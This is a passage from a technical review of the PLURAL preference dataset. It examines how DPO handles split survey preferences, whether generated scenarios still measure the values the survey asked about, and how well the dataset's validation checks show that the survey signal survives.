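The slope of the loss is $\beta[\sigma(\beta\Delta) - p]$, which is zero when $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = p$. Solving for $\Delta$ gives

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

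and therefore

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$, a 60–40 split multiplies the starting odds by 1.5. At PLURAL's value of $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10, so the same split multiplies them by about 58. The table gives the odds of A over B at the optimum for a model that starts with even odds.

| Share preferring A | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
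|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 to 1 | 1.08 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 55% | 1.2 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 2.25 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 | about 4,800 to 1 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 | over a million to 1 |

If A and B were the only possible responses, a model with odds of 58 to 1 in favor of A would give A 98% of the time, and a large minority would almost never see its view in the responses.

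Setting $\beta = 1$ solves this only if the model starts out indifferent between A and B, in which case it learns to give A exactly as often as people prefer it. If the model instead starts at nine to one for B, and 60% of people prefer A, then at $\beta = 1$ it still favours B by six to one, while at $\beta = 0.1$ it favours A by 6.4 to one. A high $\beta$ therefore preserves the model's original leaning, and a low one overcomes it by exaggerating the majority. If the country is evenly split, training doesn't move the model at any value of $\beta$.

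### What changes when every scenario is different

In PLURAL, each respondent gets their own scenarios, so every prompt has one label, and $p$ for that prompt is 1. The formula then has no finite optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that if every label favours A, the loss keeps falling as the probability of B approaches zero, however large $\beta$ is. This can happen even when people disagree, because if 80% of them prefer A and the data contain only a few labels, those labels may all favour A.

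Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), keeps the target finite. For two responses that appear equally often, the best value of $\Delta$ is $(p - \tfrac{1}{2})/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a 60–40 split multiplies the odds by 2.7, and unanimity multiplies them by 148. These changes are much smaller than DPO's, but a lukewarm respondent's triplet would still have the same target as a passionate one's.

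Certain labels can also make a model's other predictions unstable. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of A over C are the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider data in which A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 2% of the time. If one training run learns 99.99% for A over B and another learns 98.01%, they differ by less than two points. But their predictions for A over C are 99.5% and 50%. (The paper prints 96% for the higher figure, but its own formula gives 99.5%.)

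In practice, training ends long before it reaches an infinite optimum. Agarwal and colleagues went through the data once in batches of 32, or about 570 updates for Brazil's 18,157 triplets. If two countries split 60–40 in opposite directions, the formula would produce models with odds of 58 to 1 and 1 to 58. But the trained adapters were much more alike than the countries are, which suggests that training stopped far short of the optimum.

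A country's split therefore affects the model only through what it generalizes from one scenario to another. If the model treats all scenarios about divorce as roughly the same, 60 labels on one side and 40 on the other will pull the same weights in opposite directions, much as they would for a single prompt. If details in the prompt reveal which side the respondent took, the model can learn both views and when to apply each. Agarwal and colleagues found explicit demographic details in 78% of the triplets they checked, so the model has some clues. But age and schooling predict a person's values only weakly, so much of the disagreement will probably look random to the model.

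### Hidden differences and the Borda count

With more than two positions, pooling can change which one comes first. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input, such as who gave them. They prove that ordinary preference learning then ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure borrowed from voting theory:

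$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of responses and $p(a,b)$ is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers $a$ to $b$. A response's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to the others. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO follows the same rule, and that the result depends on how often each response appears in the data.

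In an invented example, 100 people rank three ways to care for an ageing parent. Of these, 51 prefer care at home, then paid care, then a state institution. The other 49 prefer paid care, then a state institution, then home. If the data include only the comparison between home care and paid care, home care wins 51 to 49. If all three pairs appear equally often, home care wins 51% of its comparisons and paid care wins 74.5%, because everyone prefers paid care to a state institution. Paid care may well be the better compromise, but the result changed because of which pairs were included, while everyone's opinions stayed the same.

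In a synthetic dataset, the generator controls how often each alternative appears because it selects the rejected view. If it tends to use the state institution as the opposing view, paid care will look more popular.

Shirali and colleagues tested how often this could happen using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much people with different political leanings favoured each answer, then varied how often each answer appeared as an alternative. The Borda ranking could change on 306 questions (20%), and the top answer could change on 136. For half of those 306 questions, shifting the frequencies from equal by a total variation distance of less than 0.23 was enough to change the ranking. These are calculations from survey answers, so they don't show how often a trained chatbot's advice would change.

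The Borda count also ignores how much is at stake for each person. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most users come from wealthy families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. The poorer users badly need the information, but the wealthier majority outvotes them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot in general recover the average benefit when people's circumstances are hidden.

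The original survey answers contain some of this information. Say that 60 people rate divorce 6 and 40 rate it 1. Their average is 4, on the disapproving side, but their triplets favour divorce 60 to 40. The average may not be the better guide, since it assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

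### Keeping more of the survey

Using the survey grades as margins would restore the average. In the divorce example, the 60 people who answered 6 have a margin of 0.5 in favour and the other 40 have a margin of 4.5 against, which averages to 1.5 against. A model trained with Whitfill and Slocum's loss would therefore lean against divorce. How far it leaned would depend on the units of the margins. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1.5 changes the odds by a factor of more than three million, while dividing all the margins by ten reduces this factor to 4.5. The survey data provide no basis for choosing between these scales. The model would also learn only one position, so the disagreement among respondents would still be lost.

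Ali and colleagues offer some support for averaging grades. People gave differing ratings in 85.3% of cases, and the researchers compared several ways of handling the disagreement. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, training on the average rating by 0.229, training on the majority vote by 0.158, and training on only unanimous ratings by 0.039. Using every rating provides more training data, which could explain some of its advantage over the majority vote. But averaging and majority voting both reduce several ratings to one, so the better result from averaging suggests that the grades themselves were useful.

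Adding a respondent's profile or some of their other answers to the model's prompt can preserve disagreement. A 60–40 split then becomes two groups that each have a consistent view. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods that infer such groups from the labels, and notes that two-way comparisons may not be enough to separate them. PLURAL is well suited to conditioning on the respondent because it already links each triplet to a respondent and their survey answers. However, the chatbot would need similar information about each user, and if it had only the user's country, it would have to pool everyone there again.

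Shirali and colleagues show that, for a single model that serves everyone, knowing which labels came from the same person is enough to correct DPO approximately. An exact correction requires a label from every type of person on every pair. Even then, if there are more than three types, any loss that trains the model directly and gives the right result has to discard every pair on which the types disagree. In their simulation with three types, this kind of training raised agreement with the average preference from 67.4% to 71.7%. Training a scoring model for each type and relabeling the pairs by average score avoids discarding data, but requires training and storing more models.

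Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train one scoring model to predict a range of scores for each response. They tested it on comparisons in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The responses could explain 0.89 of the variation for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone, but only 0.53 for the mixture. The method can therefore detect hidden disagreement without data on its cause, but it requires a separate scoring model, which DPO was designed to avoid.

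The survey's percentages could also serve as labels. If 60% of a country's respondents consider divorce justifiable, every triplet about divorce could use $p = 0.6$ in the pooled loss instead of treating one side as certain. This would keep the optimum finite, and the percentage could come from the full national sample of a thousand or more people, not just the hundred in PLURAL. But the 60% comes from a question about divorce in general, and far more people might accept divorce in a violent marriage than in a dull one.

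Matching the percentage would also be harder for long responses than for survey questions, where each answer option can be a single token. Two responses of several hundred words can differ enormously in probability because of their length and phrasing. To give each view the right share of responses, a model might have to choose a position first and then write the response.

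## Do the generated scenarios still measure the value the survey asked about?

Grades, tie labels and survey percentages only help if the two responses in a triplet differ on the value the survey asked about. Suppose a respondent picks obedience as an important quality in a child, and the generator writes about a teenager who wants to leave school against her parents' wishes. If people who picked obedience wouldn't side with the parents more often than people who didn't, the triplet lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the value it is meant to measure.

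Researchers mostly check generated scenarios by asking readers which value a text expresses, and readers usually recognise the intended one. Few researchers have tested whether people who hold a value prefer the text meant to express it, and those who did got much weaker results.

### Recognising a value and holding it

For *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) had a model generate 29,568 combinations of a scenario, a value and an action that expresses or suppresses the value. Twenty-seven annotators rated 54 of these and gave the actions an average of 4.20 out of 5 for correctness. The annotators' own values were not considered, so the ratings do not show who would choose the actions. The manual check of 50 triplets by Agarwal and colleagues has the same limit, because the survey respondents did not take part in it. Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that the traits their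 response pairs are meant to express are the generator's judgments, which no experiment has verified.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, ran both kinds of check. They took 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice, had two language models write an action for each of Schwartz's ten values, and arranged the actions into four-option multiple-choice questions. Two experts tried to pick the action that fitted a given value in 50 of these questions, and were right 91.3% of the time. Next, 47 Americans filled in a 40-item values questionnaire and chose actions in about 110 scenarios. The correlation between the values they professed and the values behind their choices was only 0.41.

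That figure appears to compare the group's averages for the ten values, so it rests on ten data points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.8. It also doesn't show whether people who care more about security than others do choose the secure option more often, which would require comparing people with one another.

### Value Portrait

Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, made this comparison with 681 people. They started with 104 real questions, 26 from each of four sources: two collections of chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum about personal disputes, and the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five short responses to each question, which gave 520 question-response pairs. On average, 46 people rated each pair, and each person rated about 35 pairs.

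Participants came from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. They rated how similar each response was to their own thoughts, on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". They then completed the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, rating how much the person in each short description resembled them. Their answers give a score for each of Schwartz's ten values. Han and colleagues put the questionnaire last so that it would not prime participants to think about values while rating the responses. They excluded anyone who failed more than two attention checks, finished a 20-minute survey in under six minutes, or gave the same answer to every item in a questionnaire.

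For each response and each value, Han and colleagues then calculated Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. If the people who score highest on security also identify most with a response, the correlation is close to 1. The researchers tagged a response with a value if the correlation was statistically significant and stronger than 0.3 in either direction. The 5,200 combinations of response and value produced 549 tags.

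Some results are surprising. For example, people who scored high on benevolence or tradition identified less with a response advising a lonely person to get back in touch with family, old friends or colleagues (correlations of −0.34 and −0.40), even though that advice seems to reflect those values. The response's strongest positive correlations were with achievement (0.49) and power (0.37).

Han and colleagues had first tried having GPT-4o write responses for particular values. They told it to act as a person deeply guided by one value, gave it the value's definition, and asked for an answer of 10 to 30 words that did not name the value. Only nine of the 80 responses (11.25%) matched the intended value. Forty-seven correlated with at least one value, but often the wrong one. When the value was power, GPT-4o advised the lonely person to "establish connections with influential circles" and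 gain social standing. Han and colleagues suggest that the model overemphasises whatever the prompt spells out, and that the result sounds too forced for real people to identify with.

They then dropped the target value and asked for five distinct, realistic and polarising responses. About 70% of these correlated with some value. This is better than the first method, but it should be compared with that method's 47 out of 80 (59%), not 11.25%.

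They also tested two older datasets that label texts with Schwartz's values, ValueNet and FULCRA. They sampled 20 items from each and asked 40 people about every item. Only one ValueNet item (5%) and two FULCRA items (10%) correlated with their labelled value. For instance, ValueNet labels "I bought her gifts from Amazon Prime" as universalism, but people who scored higher on universalism were less likely to say they would do it.

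### How much can 46 people show?

These percentages are partly low because the samples were small. The power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Han and colleagues say that they chose 46 people per response to get 80% power for a correlation of 0.3. The standard formula gives a larger number:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(0.3)}\right)^2 + 3 \approx 85$$

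The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and the artanh transformation makes the sampling error of a correlation roughly normal. With 46 people, the power is only about 53%. This also follows from the tagging rule, which rejects any response whose sample correlation is below 0.3. If the true correlation is exactly 0.3, the sample correlation will fall below 0.3 about half the time.

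A generator whose responses all had a true correlation of 0.3 would therefore have scored only around 50%, but the actual score was much lower, at 11.25%. If all 80 responses were equally good and about 46 people rated each, that score would correspond to a true correlation with the intended value of about 0.12. The correlation is weak partly because the questionnaire measures most values with two items, which makes its scores noisy and pulls correlations towards zero.

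Small samples also produce false tags. With 46 people, two unrelated measures correlate more strongly than 0.3 about 4% of the time. Over 5,200 combinations, this would produce about 220 tags by chance, so up to 40% of the 549 tags may be accidental. In the loneliness example, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with power is about 0.09 to 0.60.

The results for the older datasets are weaker still. If ten values were independent of one another, about eight in 20 items would correlate with at least one of them by chance in a sample of 40 people. Han and colleagues found nine in ValueNet and 11 in FULCRA. This evidence doesn't support their conclusion that most of the original labels probably reflect the annotators' biases and stereotypes. One match in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 25%, even before allowing for the low power.

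Taken together, the tags do contain information. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, divided the Value Portrait participants into five groups. They used four groups to estimate which values went with which responses, tested the estimates on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. People gave higher ratings to responses whose values matched their own questionnaire profile, and a result this strong would arise by chance about once in a thousand times. Written advice can therefore reflect a reader's values, but it is difficult to write advice that reflects a particular value on purpose.

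### Does starting from survey answers help?

The 11.25% does not estimate how many PLURAL triplets are right. PLURAL's generators received a person's answers to specific questions, while GPT-4o in the pilot received only the name and definition of a broad value. "Men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce" is much less open to interpretation than "power". PLURAL's responses also come in opposing pairs. Someone who dislikes chatbot advice in general will give a low rating to any response shown alone, whatever its values, but can still say which of two responses is closer to their own view.

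Han and colleagues also use a different standard of success, which is whether a response separates people who hold a value from people who don't. A triplet only has to rank the right response first for one respondent. If nearly everyone in a country would report a safety hazard, a response that recommends reporting it won't correlate with any value, but it will still be the right choice for almost any respondent. When the generator writes for someone with unusual survey answers, it may also label a response as preferred that nobody would choose, including that person.

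However, PLURAL's instructions seem likely to cause the kind of exaggeration that spoiled the pilot, because the generator must infer a value, express it without using the survey's words, and argue for it strongly. The newer models may exaggerate less than GPT-4o, but only a test on people could show whether they do.

### Ten survey items in Vietnam

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) comes closer to such a test because its scenarios start from survey items. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash turned ten items behind the Inglehart–Welzel map into dilemmas about family, work or the law, each with two options. One dilemma, for the item on the importance of religion, is whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones.

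Two human reviewers, one from India and one from Vietnam, and the language model Claude Opus 4.7 checked 300 of the scenarios. A scenario passed if it fitted the survey topic, was realistic, and did not make one option look morally better. 296 scenarios (98.7%) passed by majority vote.

This result is less decisive than it sounds, because the reviewers rarely objected to the same scenarios. At least one reviewer objected to 61 scenarios, and in 57 of those cases the other two did not object. Claude found 25 scenarios biased towards one option, one human reviewer found 15, and the other found none. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was close to zero for every pair of reviewers. As Dang and colleagues point out, kappa tends to be low when almost everything passes. Even so, if the scenarios had obvious faults, the reviewers would probably have found some of the same ones.

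Dang and colleagues then surveyed 65 Vietnamese people online. Each answered the ten original questions and made choices in 30 scenarios, three for each question. The researchers used logistic regression to test whether a person's survey answer predicted which option they chose, and Spearman's correlation to compare the survey answer with an "alignment count" from 0 to 3. The p-values below are adjusted for testing ten items, and values under 0.05 count as significant.

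| Survey item | Correlation | p (correlation) | p (regression) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | 0.65 | <0.001 | 0.836 |
| Respect for authority | 0.58 | <0.001 | 0.897 |
| Homosexuality | 0.57 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Independence or obedience in children | 0.41 | 0.002 | 0.633 |
| Happiness | 0.20 | 0.191 | 0.632 |
| Signing petitions | 0.13 | 0.436 | 0.534 |
| National pride | 0.12 | 0.436 | 0.633 |
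| Abortion | 0.07 | 0.580 | 0.001 |
| Economic security or self-expression as national priority | −0.11 | 0.436 | 0.838 |
| Trust in people | −0.30 | 0.034 | 0.534 |

Six items are significant on at least one test, which Dang and colleagues take as support for the scenarios where the survey item has a clear counterpart. One of the six, trust, has a negative correlation. If the scores run in the direction the paper describes, people who trust others chose the wary option more often. The negative sign could also come from a coding error. The WVS records trust as 1 and caution as 2, so if nobody reversed the item, the correlation would be negative even though trusting people chose the trusting option more often. Trust should not count as support until someone has checked the coding, which leaves at most five items.

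The results of the two tests also conflict more than they should. The importance of God has the highest correlation, but the regression showed no sign that it predicted people's choices. The reason may be the alignment count, which the paper does not define clearly. If it counts choices on one fixed side, such as the secular one, a high correlation is good evidence. But if it counts choices that agree with the person's own survey answer, the correlation could be perfect even if survey answers had no influence on choices. For example, if everybody picked the secular option in all three scenarios, secular people would score 3 and religious people 0.

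The regression doesn't have this problem, and only homosexuality and abortion pass it. Of those two, only homosexuality also passes the other test. A table of survey answers against choices for each item would show which interpretation is right. The reviewers' pass rate was 98.7%, but so far there is clear evidence of a link for only one or two items in ten. Some of the other items may have a weaker link that a sample of 65 people was too small to detect. Even without the adjustment, a true correlation of 0.3 would reach significance only about two-thirds of the time.

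Only some of this applies to PLURAL, which uses different generators and produces full responses rather than the short options Dang and colleagues use. But one of the failures, on signing petitions, is closely related to PLURAL's Brazilian example, which is about joining strikes. Both actions are on the same WVS card.

### Added considerations

Dang and colleagues attribute several of the failures to what the scenarios added. The survey asks how happy people are, but the scenarios make them choose between happiness and duty. An unhappy person might well choose happiness because they want more of it. The survey asks how proud people are of their nationality, but the scenarios set nationalism against cosmopolitanism, and plenty of proud people have nothing against foreigners. In the last case, the survey asks what the respondent's country should prioritize, but the scenarios ask what an individual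 should do with their own life.

The holiday dilemma has a similar weakness, because two people who would both call religion very important in their lives might choose differently. A devout Catholic might oppose elective holidays because they remove Christmas from the calendar, while a devout Muslim in the same company might welcome the chance to take Eid off.

Such additions are hard to avoid. The survey item on obedience doesn't mention a teenager's future, but a scenario is only a dilemma if obedience conflicts with something else that matters. As with the reasons for a stance, the generator can at least vary what it adds, so that obedience conflicts with education in one scenario, safety in another and friendship in a third.

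### People who don't choose what they say they value

Even a perfect scenario would not reproduce the survey answers exactly, because, as psychologists have long known, people don't always act on the values they profess. Huang and colleagues say this is commonly because people describe themselves flatteringly and because what they do depends on the situation. A person can sincerely value honesty and still lie to spare a friend's feelings.

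Huang and colleagues interpret their correlation of 0.41 as a gap of this kind, between knowing and acting. But their participants only chose among written options, as they had in the questionnaire, so the result may equally reflect flawed options or inconsistent choices. Each participant saw five scenarios twice, with the options in a different order, and chose the same option 69.4% of the time. Guessing among four options would give 25%.

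Inconsistency of this size limits how strong any correlation can be. If $\rho$ is the true correlation between a value and the tendency to choose a certain way, the correlation that a study can expect to observe is

$$r = \rho\sqrt{R_v R_c}$$

where $R_v$ and $R_c$ are the reliabilities of the value score and of the choices, meaning the share of the variation in each that isn't noise. With a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, a study would observe only 0.33. Asking about several scenarios for each value helps, because the noise partly averages out.

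When a person's survey answer and scenario choice differ, it is also unclear which one a triplet should follow. Suppose a man tells an interviewer that avoiding a fare is never justifiable, but would board the train in a scenario where the ticket machine is broken. PLURAL's label would follow his survey answer. That may be right if the aim is to represent the principles people endorse, since his choice in the scenario could be a lapse he would regret. If the aim is to give advice he would find sensible, that choice is the better guide because it takes into account a circumstance the interviewer never mentioned. A study should record both responses and not treat every mismatch as the generator's mistake.

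### The generator's stereotypes

The generator can also replace the respondent's values with those it associates with people like them. Han and colleagues tested such associations by giving GPT-4o personas that differed in one demographic trait, such as gender. They compared the resulting value scores with those of 37,498 people in the European Social Survey.

| Difference in value score | GPT-4o | People |
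|---|---|---|
| Conformity, men minus women | +0.51 | 0.02 (direction not stated) |
| Tradition, men minus women | +0.58 | −0.11 |
| Self-direction, men minus women | −0.37 | +0.03 |
| Hedonism, left minus right | +0.74 | +0.03 |
| Stimulation, left minus right | +0.39 | +0.07 |

GPT-4o portrayed men as far more traditional than women, but in the survey women are slightly more traditional. It also turned small political differences into large ones. Yet it missed differences by age. Europeans value conformity, tradition and security more the older they are, but GPT-4o's scores showed no consistent pattern. The human scores come from a standard questionnaire and the model's from Value Portrait, so the sizes of these differences are not strictly comparable, but the reversed gender difference is harder to attribute to the change of measure.

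Song and colleagues found a different failure in eight open models. Giving a model a demographic persona changed its questionnaire answers much as answers differ between real demographic groups, but it did not produce the same changes in how likely the model was to write particular responses to everyday questions. A generator might therefore predict how a 60-year-old would fill in the survey and still write that person's everyday responses as it would anyone else's.

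Using three generators doesn't necessarily help. Huang and colleagues compared ten leading models, five American and five Chinese, and found correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between the values in their choices. Correlations between pairs of human participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of this contrast arises because most of the models answered thousands of questions and each person only about 110, so chance affected the human profiles more. But models from different companies evidently favour similar values by default.

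The language of the text can also matter. Zhang and colleagues found that some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi than in English. PLURAL's triplets for Indians are in English, so the generators may fill gaps in the survey answers with their English-language defaults. Their Hindi defaults may or may not be closer to what Indians think.

PLURAL is better protected against these problems than a persona prompt because the generator receives the respondent's actual answers. If a woman says that men do not make better political leaders, her age and schooling shouldn't change the position the generator gives her. Stereotypes can more easily influence details the answers leave open, such as the reasons for a position, the person's job and the exceptions they would allow.

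### Testing the triplets on the people who answered

None of these studies had people answer the survey items and then choose between the two responses in triplets written from those items. A study like this would be fairly simple to run. For example, researchers could recruit 200 people in Brazil, ask them PLURAL's question groups in Portuguese, and run the generator on their answers. A few weeks later, when the participants had mostly forgotten their answers, the researchers would show them pairs of responses, unlabeled and in random order, and ask which response in each pair they would rather receive.

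Each person should judge some triplets written from their own survey answers and some written from the answers of people who took the opposite side. If 80% choose the "preferred" response in their own triplets and 75% of their opponents choose it too, the survey answers account for only five percentage points. The rest is general appeal, which could simply come from the response being longer or better written.

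To compare question groups, many people also need to judge the same triplets. Let $v_{ig}$ be the answer of person $i$ to the question behind group $g$, and let A be the response that fits a higher answer. One can then estimate

$$\log\frac{\Pr(i \text{ chooses A in scenario } j)}{\Pr(i \text{ chooses B in scenario } j)} = \alpha_j + \beta_g v_{ig}$$

where $\alpha_j$ captures how attractive A is to everyone and $\beta_g$ shows how much the survey answer matters. On the ten-point justifiability scale, a $\beta_g$ of 0.2 would mean that someone who answered 10 has about six times the odds of choosing A as someone who answered 1. A $\beta_g$ near zero would mean that the scenarios have lost the value, however well they read.

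A few additions would help to explain bad results:

- **Repeated pairs.** If people make the same choice 80% of the time when they see a pair again, and every choice is equally reliable, even a perfect label could match only about 89% of their choices.
- **Swapped profiles.** The generator would receive the same survey answers with a different sex, age or education. If people then choose differently, the profile is affecting more than the setting.
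- **A separate question about quality.** *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) had 52 people rate how logically a response supported its advice, and told them to ignore whether they agreed. Asking for this rating as well as a preference would reveal whether one side is simply better argued.
- **Room for "neither".** A person may agree with a response's advice and reject its reasons, and a forced choice would hide that.

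If 200 people each judged 40 pairs, they would make 8,000 choices. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes 85 people per triplet, so those choices would cover 94 triplets, or about two for each of the 41 question groups. This is too few to certify individual triplets but enough for a first look at which groups work, and pooling the triplets in a group would make the estimates more precise. Huang and colleagues paid each participant $20 for a session of about two hours, plus a platform fee of one-third. At that rate, 200 people would cost about $5,300. Repeating the study in Zimbabwe or Malaysia would be harder, because Agarwal and colleagues could not find enough participants there on Prolific.

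## How can one test whether the dataset keeps the survey's signal?

A survey's signal is the information in people's answers about what they value. The most direct way to test whether the triplets keep it is to ask people to judge triplets written from their own answers, but researchers can also learn a lot without recruiting anyone, by comparing the triplets with the survey. Agarwal and colleagues ran four such checks on PLURAL and got good results on all four. However, a dataset could pass most of these checks even if its triplets no longer matched the respondents they came from.

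### Predicting a respondent's country

Agarwal and colleagues took 500 respondents, 100 each from Brazil, India, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, and trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) to predict a person's country from their survey answers. The classifier was right for 89.4% of the people it had not been trained on, compared with 20% for random guessing.

They then tried the same thing with the triplets. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. With Google's EmbeddingGemma, they calculated for each respondent $i$

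$$v_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{k=1}^{n_i}\big[e(y_{w,k}) - e(y_{\ell,k})\big]$$

where $e(y)$ is the embedding of a response and $n_i$ is the number of that person's triplets in the sample, about 50 on average. Given only these averaged differences, the classifier was right 78.0% of the time.

The subtraction is there because the generator was given each person's country. Its responses mention things like the writer Rabindranath Tagore or a Brazilian *bairro* (neighbourhood), and a classifier could identify the country from those words alone. If both responses in a pair mention Tagore, subtracting one embedding from the other removes most of the clue. But it doesn't remove clues that appear mainly in one of the two responses. Suppose the preferred responses for Japanese respondents often cite *meiwaku*, the idea that one shouldn't cause trouble for others, and the dispreferred responses rarely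 do. A classifier could then identify Japan from the averages even if nobody's survey answers suggested that reason.

In the worst case, the generator would ignore the survey answers and give every Japanese respondent the stereotypical Japanese view. Five stereotypes are easier to tell apart than 500 people with overlapping opinions, so accuracy would probably go up. An accuracy of 78% could therefore mean that the triplets kept most of the real differences between countries, or that they lost many and gained some invented ones.

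Language models can invent such differences. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, had four open models answer six WVS questions as people from six countries. They measured how far each country's answers were from the average of all six, and compared this with the same distance for real respondents. When the models were given only a person's country, the differences between countries were 184% to 461% of their real size. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also used WVS questions, and found that country influenced three models' answers more strongly than it influences real people's in nearly all of the 32 combinations tested.

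Models can also shrink the differences between countries. When Chae and colleagues used detailed personas whose traits did not depend on the country, the differences fell to 14–28% of their real size. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that every model it tested estimated less variation between societies than a survey had measured. Prompting in local languages instead of English removed 22–69% of the shortfall. PLURAL's use of English may therefore shrink some differences while the country names exaggerate others.

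*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) explains why a model's output alone can't show whether the dataset keeps the survey's signal. Naming a country can move a model towards what people there think or towards what is commonly said about them, and the output looks the same either way. Testing PLURAL requires a comparison set written from the same profiles without any survey answers. If the classifier were right 75% of the time on that set, the answers would have contributed very little to the 78% accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues did train one model on triplets for invented Indian personas, but that changed the people as well as removing the survey answers.

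The 89.4% is not a pure measure of values either, because the classifier can use anything that makes answers differ between countries, including response styles, translation and survey method (the Japanese answered by post). It may also need only a few items. The importance of religion alone probably separates most Zimbabweans from most Japanese, so the classifier could do well even if the triplets had lost the signal for most of the 41 question groups.

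### Comparing the distances between people

Country prediction doesn't show whether the triplets preserve differences *within* a country. For this, Agarwal and colleagues measured how far apart the respondents in each country were, once using their survey answers and once using their averaged embeddings. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs, so each country has two lists of 4,950 distances. They divided each distance by the average for its dataset, because survey codes and embeddings have different scales, and compared the lists using the Wasserstein distance. For two lists of equal length, one can calculate this by sorting both and averaging the gaps between the entries:

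$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|d_{(k)} - d'_{(k)}\right|$$

The result was 0.051 on average, or about 5% of the typical distance between two people.

Sorting the distances removes the information about which pair each belongs to. Suppose three Brazilians rate abortion on the ten-point justifiability scale, and Ana answers 1, Bruno 2 and Carla 10. The generator mixes up Ana and Carla, so Ana's triplets defend abortion and Carla's condemn it.

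| Pair | Distance in the survey | Distance in the triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Bruno | 1 | 8 |
| Bruno and Carla | 8 | 1 |
| Ana and Carla | 9 | 9 |

Both columns contain a 1, an 8 and a 9, so the Wasserstein distance between them is zero, a perfect score, even though two of the three people have the wrong views. Boutin and Kemper (2004), in *On Reconstructing n-Point Configurations from the Distribution of Distances or Areas*, prove that a list of the distances between points almost always determines the shape they form. The list does not identify the individual points or distinguish a shape from its mirror image.

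Both checks would also give the same results if someone swapped the preferred and dispreferred responses in every triplet, so that a model would learn the opposite of what every respondent said. Each $v_i$ would become $-v_i$, which leaves the distances between people unchanged, and a classifier trained on the reversed data would predict countries just as well.

It is also hard to know whether 0.051 is small, because Agarwal and colleagues do not report what score unrelated text would get. Distances between long lists of numbers tend to cluster around their average, whatever the numbers mean. Suppose both sets of distances were bell-shaped around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in the survey and 0.09 in the triplets. The Wasserstein distance would still be about 0.05, even though much of the contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs had been lost.

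*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) cites research showing that general-purpose sentence embeddings struggle when a negation or an opposite reverses the meaning. "Join the strike" and "don't join the strike" share most of their words, and PLURAL's pairs differ in this way. Full-length responses are easier to tell apart because they also give different reasons, but the generator invented those reasons, and the embeddings may mostly reflect them.

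Studies of simulated respondents often stop at the same level. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) distinguishes reproducing the spread of people's answers from reproducing each person's answers. Shuffling the predictions among people preserves the spread but destroys the match with individuals. Of the 52 empirical papers it reviewed that used such predictions, only six compared them with each participant's own answers across several questions.

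### Looking for repeated scenarios

A generator might write nearly the same scenario for every elderly Japanese man who values family. To check for this, Agarwal and colleagues grouped respondents with similar demographics and values, and compared the embeddings of prompts written for different people in the same group. Of 150,070 pairs of prompts, 3.3% had a similarity above 0.75.

The comparison was probably limited to prompts from the same question group. If every prompt had been compared with every other, two people with 205 triplets each would have produced 42,025 pairs, so fewer than four pairs of people would have accounted for the whole total. That makes 3.3% a reasonably good result, though it would mean little if most of the pairs were about unrelated topics, such as religion and tax.

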